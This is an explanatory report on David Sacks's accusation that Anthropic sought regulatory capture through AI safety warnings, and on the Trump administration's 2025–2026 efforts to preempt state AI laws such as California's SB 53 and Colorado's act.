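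Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is harder to interpret. The company pushed for changes to the bill in 2024 and got many of them, but never fully endorsed it. Amodei told KQED that he'd had "mixed feelings" because the bill required precise tests that would soon go out of date. If Anthropic had simply wanted to burden its rivals, the tougher bill should have appealed to it. Sacks's side could answer that a company seeking capture wants the law closest to what it already does, not the toughest one, and that SB 53 was such a law.

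Anthropic's preference for a federal standard is also weak evidence against regulatory capture, since a company can shape a federal rule to suit itself as easily as a state one. It does count against the idea that the company wanted a frenzy of state laws. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that the federal government was better placed to handle frontier safety than "a patchwork of state regulations", a position close to Sacks's own.

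In its endorsement, Anthropic also suggested ways to go further. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. The last suggestion should worry anyone who fears capture, because startups would have to keep up with changing rules, while companies with full-time lobbyists would get a chance to influence each change.

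Critics in the administration also objected to Anthropic's hiring of officials who had worked on AI under President Biden, among them Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. Amodei replied that the company had hired Republicans too and had senior former Trump officials on an advisory council. The hires help explain why the White House distrusted Anthropic, but they have little bearing on SB 53, because former federal officials had no vote in the California legislature.

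### Are the warnings sincere?

Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, doubted that Anthropic exaggerates the danger on purpose, as "fear-mongering" implies. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that they and Sacks disagree about what AI is. In his account, Sacks sees gradual progress and healthy competition, while Clark thinks AI may learn to improve itself and then advance much faster.

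Clark and Amodei were also worried before they had Anthropic to promote. They published the burning boat example in a December 2016 blog post, when both worked at OpenAI. If the warnings were meant to win favours in Washington, they have worked badly. In June 2026 federal export controls forced Anthropic to disable its Mythos model for all users for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had had a far rougher time with the administration than OpenAI. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because a cynical strategy can also fail.

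Other critics of the industry accept part of Sacks's charge. 404 Media noted that many of them think talk of dangerous AI is self-serving because it makes AI companies seem more powerful and valuable. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety quoted by Albergotti, agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned, but thought this made things worse. He considered the company hypocritical for building the technology it warns about, and thought its example makes it acceptable for anyone else to do the same.

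People can both believe a warning and profit from it. Anthropic would probably have backed a transparency law that it could easily meet, and opposed a ban on such laws, whether it was sincere, calculating or both, so we can't infer its motive from its lobbying record. Internal emails about using SB 53 to hold back competitors would be evidence of capture, but Sacks didn't cite anything of the kind.

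### Sacks's own investments

Sacks's critics said that he was the one shaping policy for private gain. Around the start of December 2025, The New York Times published an investigation of his holdings and concluded that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role, as quoted by Fortune (2025). The Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, 449 of them in AI companies that his policies could help, according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*.

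Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold about $200 million of crypto assets, and a White House memo covered by Axios (2025) later showed him divesting from AI companies including xAI and Meta. For much of what he still held, he relied on ethics waivers, which allow an official to work on matters that could affect his own investments.

Special government employees often receive such waivers, but Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's "sham ethics waivers". In an interview for Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), she said they lacked rigorous analysis and amounted to a promise not to prosecute him.

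Sacks denied that he was benefiting. He said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments, that the job had cost him "a lot of money", and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. He also hired a defamation law firm to write to the Times, which stood by its reporting. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks on AI, said he objected more to Sacks's judgment than to his conflicts of interest.

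We can't tell from the number of companies how much money Sacks stood to make, or from which policy. An investor in startups has little to gain from getting rid of SB 53 and more to gain from blocking laws like Colorado's. Sacks's financial interests don't make him wrong about Anthropic, but anyone who dismisses Anthropic's arguments because it profits from them should treat his arguments the same way.

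### How Sacks renewed the charge in 2026

In 2026 the argument moved from state transparency laws to whether the federal government should check models before release. In May Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, cited the Food and Drug Administration as a comparison. Tech Policy Press reported that Sacks told Fox Business the real issue was foreign models, including Chinese ones, which would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He wanted to strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies.

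Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary 90-day review then under discussion, while Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the push against it. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that Sacks welcomed the different order Trump signed on 2 June and answered fears that it could become an "FDA for AI" by saying that it ruled out a new licensing system. In those remarks he was defending Trump's order, not attacking Anthropic.

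Sacks criticized Anthropic again in July, over open models, which anyone can download and modify. On his podcast he objected to efforts to label Chinese open models as tainted by stolen intellectual property. He said American startups such as Cursor had built products on one of these models, and that the label would scare others away. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". This time he could point to actual companies that would be worse off, which he had not done with SB 53.

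In August the investor Gavin Baker said on the same podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei had talked about Anthropic perhaps becoming the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei answered on X that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried to make proposals that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost.

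Sacks replied that any new agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, granted that large companies find rules easier to follow, but pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. That doesn't fully answer the point about queues, because a startup with a few months of cash can't wait for approval as long as Anthropic can. The capture argument is therefore stronger against an approval system than against SB 53, which doesn't require approval.

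On 13 September, Amodei said "We need to slow down" in CBS News' interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Sacks had already told Anthropic and OpenAI on X that they were free to slow down by themselves. He told them to stop asking for antitrust law to be suspended "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In his own CBS News interview that month, Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

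By October Sacks was making a narrower and better argument. He wrote on X that an "Anthropic-written" safety bill was going around Congress, and that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected to its threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's, which he said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A fixed threshold does catch more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. The effect on startups would depend on whether the bill also exempts companies with low revenue, as SB 53 does for most of its duties.

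## How did his criticism feed the drive for federal preemption, and what came of it?

Sacks wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI developers. Congress refused twice in 2025, so Trump signed an executive order that repeated several of Sacks's arguments and gave his office a role in almost every step. By December 2026 the Justice Department had joined one lawsuit, against Colorado, but neither Congress nor a court had overridden a state AI law.

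### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation to Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort. Sacks, Michael Kratsios, Microsoft and Meta supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

The ban nearly survived in a weaker form. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes the last three days. On Sunday 29 June, Cruz agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and the use of artists' likenesses. That night the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, published an analysis showing that the new text might not protect those laws. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders, and Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly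 phoned Blackburn's office. She dropped the deal on Monday, and early Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz saw that he was going to lose and backed the removal himself.

MeriTalk reported that Sacks later called the moratorium "well-intentioned and well-motivated". He thought it failed because Republicans didn't want to be seen helping "Big Tech", which he accused of censoring them during the pandemic. Bannon's part in the defeat fits that explanation, but Sacks left out the disputes over child safety and people's likenesses that ended Blackburn's deal. Transformer guessed that a ban limited to laws on extreme risks would have passed. If so, laws like SB 53 were the easiest for Sacks's side to attack in Congress, even though his arguments about startups applied poorly to them.

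### The defence bill and the leaked draft

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Trump supported him on Truth Social on 18 November, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warning about "Woke AI" and China (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

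Sacks had made all three points on his podcast in October, so he may well have been Trump's source. But Trump's post also mentioned "Black George Washington", an example Sacks used in his own X post three weeks later, so we can't tell from the shared wording who borrowed from whom.

Republicans were divided over preemption. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed it, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wanted states to keep "some role". In early December the party's leaders left preemption out of the defence bill. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this "a significant loss for Trump and Sacks".

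The White House had already drafted an executive order as another route to preemption, and the draft leaked on 19 November. Its text, reproduced in *Rumored Trump EO*, said California's SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks, and blamed the state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

Five weeks earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The match is so close that whoever wrote the passage almost certainly had his post in mind, but that doesn't prove Sacks wrote it. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* called him the "more likely author", but this was a guess based on his views. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) provides better evidence of his involvement. It cites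 a summary of the draft showing that he would take part in most of the work the draft gave to agencies.

Sacks's role became part of the controversy. *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* quotes a technology policy adviser close to the White House, who called the draft "definitely a consolidation, as it were, of his power". Bannon attacked the draft on his show, and the White House let the planned signing date of 21 November pass.

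### What Executive Order 14365 told agencies to do

Trump signed a revised order on 11 December 2025, with Sacks and Cruz beside him in the Oval Office. Trump complained that companies might need "50 different approvals from 50 different states" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*), although the California, New York and Colorado laws require no such approvals.

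The order, published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set six things in motion:

- The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It could argue, for example, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations.
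- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any law that makes AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or forces companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce also had to deny states on the list some of their money from a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed. This covered "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
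- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. The theory is that if a state makes a company change a truthful answer, obeying the state means deceiving the customer.
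- Sacks and Kratsios had to write a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The Commerce list mattered most because other steps depended on it. States could lose broadband money for being on the list, and the FCC's deadline would not start without it. The FCC proceeding was the biggest threat to SB 53, which is mainly a reporting law.

The order required the legislative recommendation to leave in place otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, and rules on the states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the recommendation, so the order did not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law, although Sacks said of "kids safety" at the signing that "we're not pushing back on that".

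Gavin Newsom's office replied the same day with *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), which accused Trump and Sacks of "running a con".

### How much of the order came from Sacks?

The order opens with three complaints: that 50 sets of rules are hard on startups, that Colorado's law may force models to give false results, and that some state laws interfere with interstate commerce. Sacks had made the first two publicly in October. He made the third on X on 8 December, but the leaked draft had already included it, and Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers had discussed it in September. His third complaint is therefore better described as agreement with the order than as influence on it.

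The November draft had no exemptions. On 8 December, three days before the signing, Sacks wrote that states could still regulate child safety and local AI infrastructure, according to MRC Free Speech America. He evidently knew what the final order would say, or had helped to decide it. But he may also have accepted the exemptions because they were politically necessary, since the moratorium had failed partly over child safety.

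The signed order dropped both the attack on SB 53 and the passage about regulatory capture. It names only Colorado's law. This fits the doubt Sacks expressed the next day about whether the administration would challenge California, though Commerce could still have put California's law on its list.

Sacks's formal role grew despite the backlash. The draft gave his office a part in five of the six sections that direct agencies, and the final text extended this to all six by adding a right to be consulted on grant conditions. These provisions are the clearest documentary evidence of his influence, although they don't show what he advised. The role came with his post, so he lost it when he left in March.

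Others besides Sacks pushed for the order. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) says he "championed" it, but also that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for months.

### What the agencies carried out

The results were patchy. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, published on 29 November 2026, reviewed a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws. It covered the order, a legislative framework, a proposed FTC statement and the Colorado litigation, but did not mention a published Commerce list or an FCC proceeding.

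| Step | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | Justice Department joined the case against Colorado's 2024 act |
| Commerce list of state laws | 11 March 2026 | No published list in Broadband Breakfast's review |
| Broadband funding condition | 11 March 2026 | No sign by mid-June that the White House had withheld money |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the list | No proceeding in Broadband Breakfast's review |
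| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July 2026; still a proposal in late November |
| Legislative recommendation | None | Published on 20 March 2026 |

The information on funding comes from an Associated Press story that Newsday carried on 14 June. The story says the White House had not indicated that it would go to court over a state's AI law either, which overlooks the Colorado case.

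Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had told Nguyen that the draft order, if it had any effect, would mainly discourage states from passing laws. A state might give in because winning its money back in court would take too long. States overall showed little sign of being discouraged. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, and Republicans sponsored some of them.

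### The pressure on Utah

The White House also lobbied individual states. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia had introduced HB 286, a bill modelled on SB 53. It had the same $500 million revenue threshold and a similar provision for federal incident-reporting rules to replace the state's. It also required companies whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users to publish a plan for protecting minors.

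On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Officials spoke to Fiefia several times, urging him to drop the bill and telling him that no change would satisfy them.

This is hard to reconcile with what Sacks had said he wanted. The bill spared startups, followed an existing law, and dealt partly with child safety. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* makes this argument and adds that Sacks had praised New York's governor for bringing the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Fiefia's bill had been close to SB 53 from the start.

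Sacks had said he was going after only the most onerous state laws. A defender of the White House could argue that even identical state laws mean more offices to report to, and that states can make them stricter later, as Illinois did with audits. But that would be a reason to oppose every state frontier law.

Model Republic attributes the Utah campaign to Sacks but gives no direct evidence that he asked for the letter, which came from a different White House office. The letter certainly served his policy. A week later Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said that states must have a role in regulating AI. The pressure may have worked anyway, since Utah still had no frontier safety law when Illinois became the third state with one in July.

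### Colorado replaces its law

The administration's legal threat led to a court case only in Colorado. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the state's 2024 act, and the Justice Department joined the case as a party.

Colorado's legislature replaced the act before any court ruled. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed the narrower new law, SB 26-189, which relies mainly on notice and disclosure. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

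Sacks got much of what he wanted, since the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination was the part he had attacked most. But it's hard to say how much the federal pressure contributed. Colorado had delayed the act in August 2025, months before the order, and Polis had been wary of it since 2024. Lawmakers in other states were also giving up on broad rules against AI bias because their governors considered them too burdensome. The lawsuit probably reinforced a move away from such rules that had already begun.

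The replacement also meant that no judge decided whether the original act made models give untruthful answers. Seven weeks later, the FTC proposed its policy statement anyway, saying that a law like Colorado's was "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out how an agency reads the law, and courts don't have to agree.

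### Congress tries again

The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, six days before Sacks announced he was leaving his post. Under the order, Sacks and Kratsios were to prepare the recommendation, so this is the proposal most directly tied to Sacks's office. In it, the White House asked Congress to override conflicting state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard" and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech.

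By June, the White House was offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Free speech groups objected. The offer resembled the bargain that had tempted Blackburn a year earlier, when she hoped Cruz would advance her child-safety bill.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a different plan, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI.

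Unlike most preemption proposals, the draft would have put federal duties in place of the state laws it blocked. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks much like those SB 53 requires, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. The bill would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

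The draft gave Sacks a single rulebook for frontier developers, but only for three years. It did much less for the startup selling hiring software, because laws like Colorado's apply largely to the use of AI. A federal standard with duties similar to SB 53's was also close to what Anthropic had asked for. The available reporting doesn't show that Sacks was involved in the draft.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said states would be unable to respond to new harms from a fast-moving technology. The Associated Press reported strong criticism from leading members of both parties.

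Obernolte and Trahan later introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reporting. It would leave in place general laws, protections for minors, and rules for companies that use AI. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's larger risks before the midterm elections.

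### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). They take control in January 2027 and plan a "flood" of AI bills (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026).

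On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would make the FRONTIER Act quite different from what Sacks wanted. The Act would set a federal minimum, and states could keep stricter rules. Illinois, for example, could keep its yearly audits if they protected people better than the federal requirements did. Developers would get a common baseline but could still face different rules in different states. Companies and states could also fight in court over which state laws count as "more protective".

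Trump can veto any such bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for a light-touch compromise. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that Democrats can't put off AI rules until 2028 in the hope of a friendlier president. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. SB 53 remains in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect days before the new Congress takes office.
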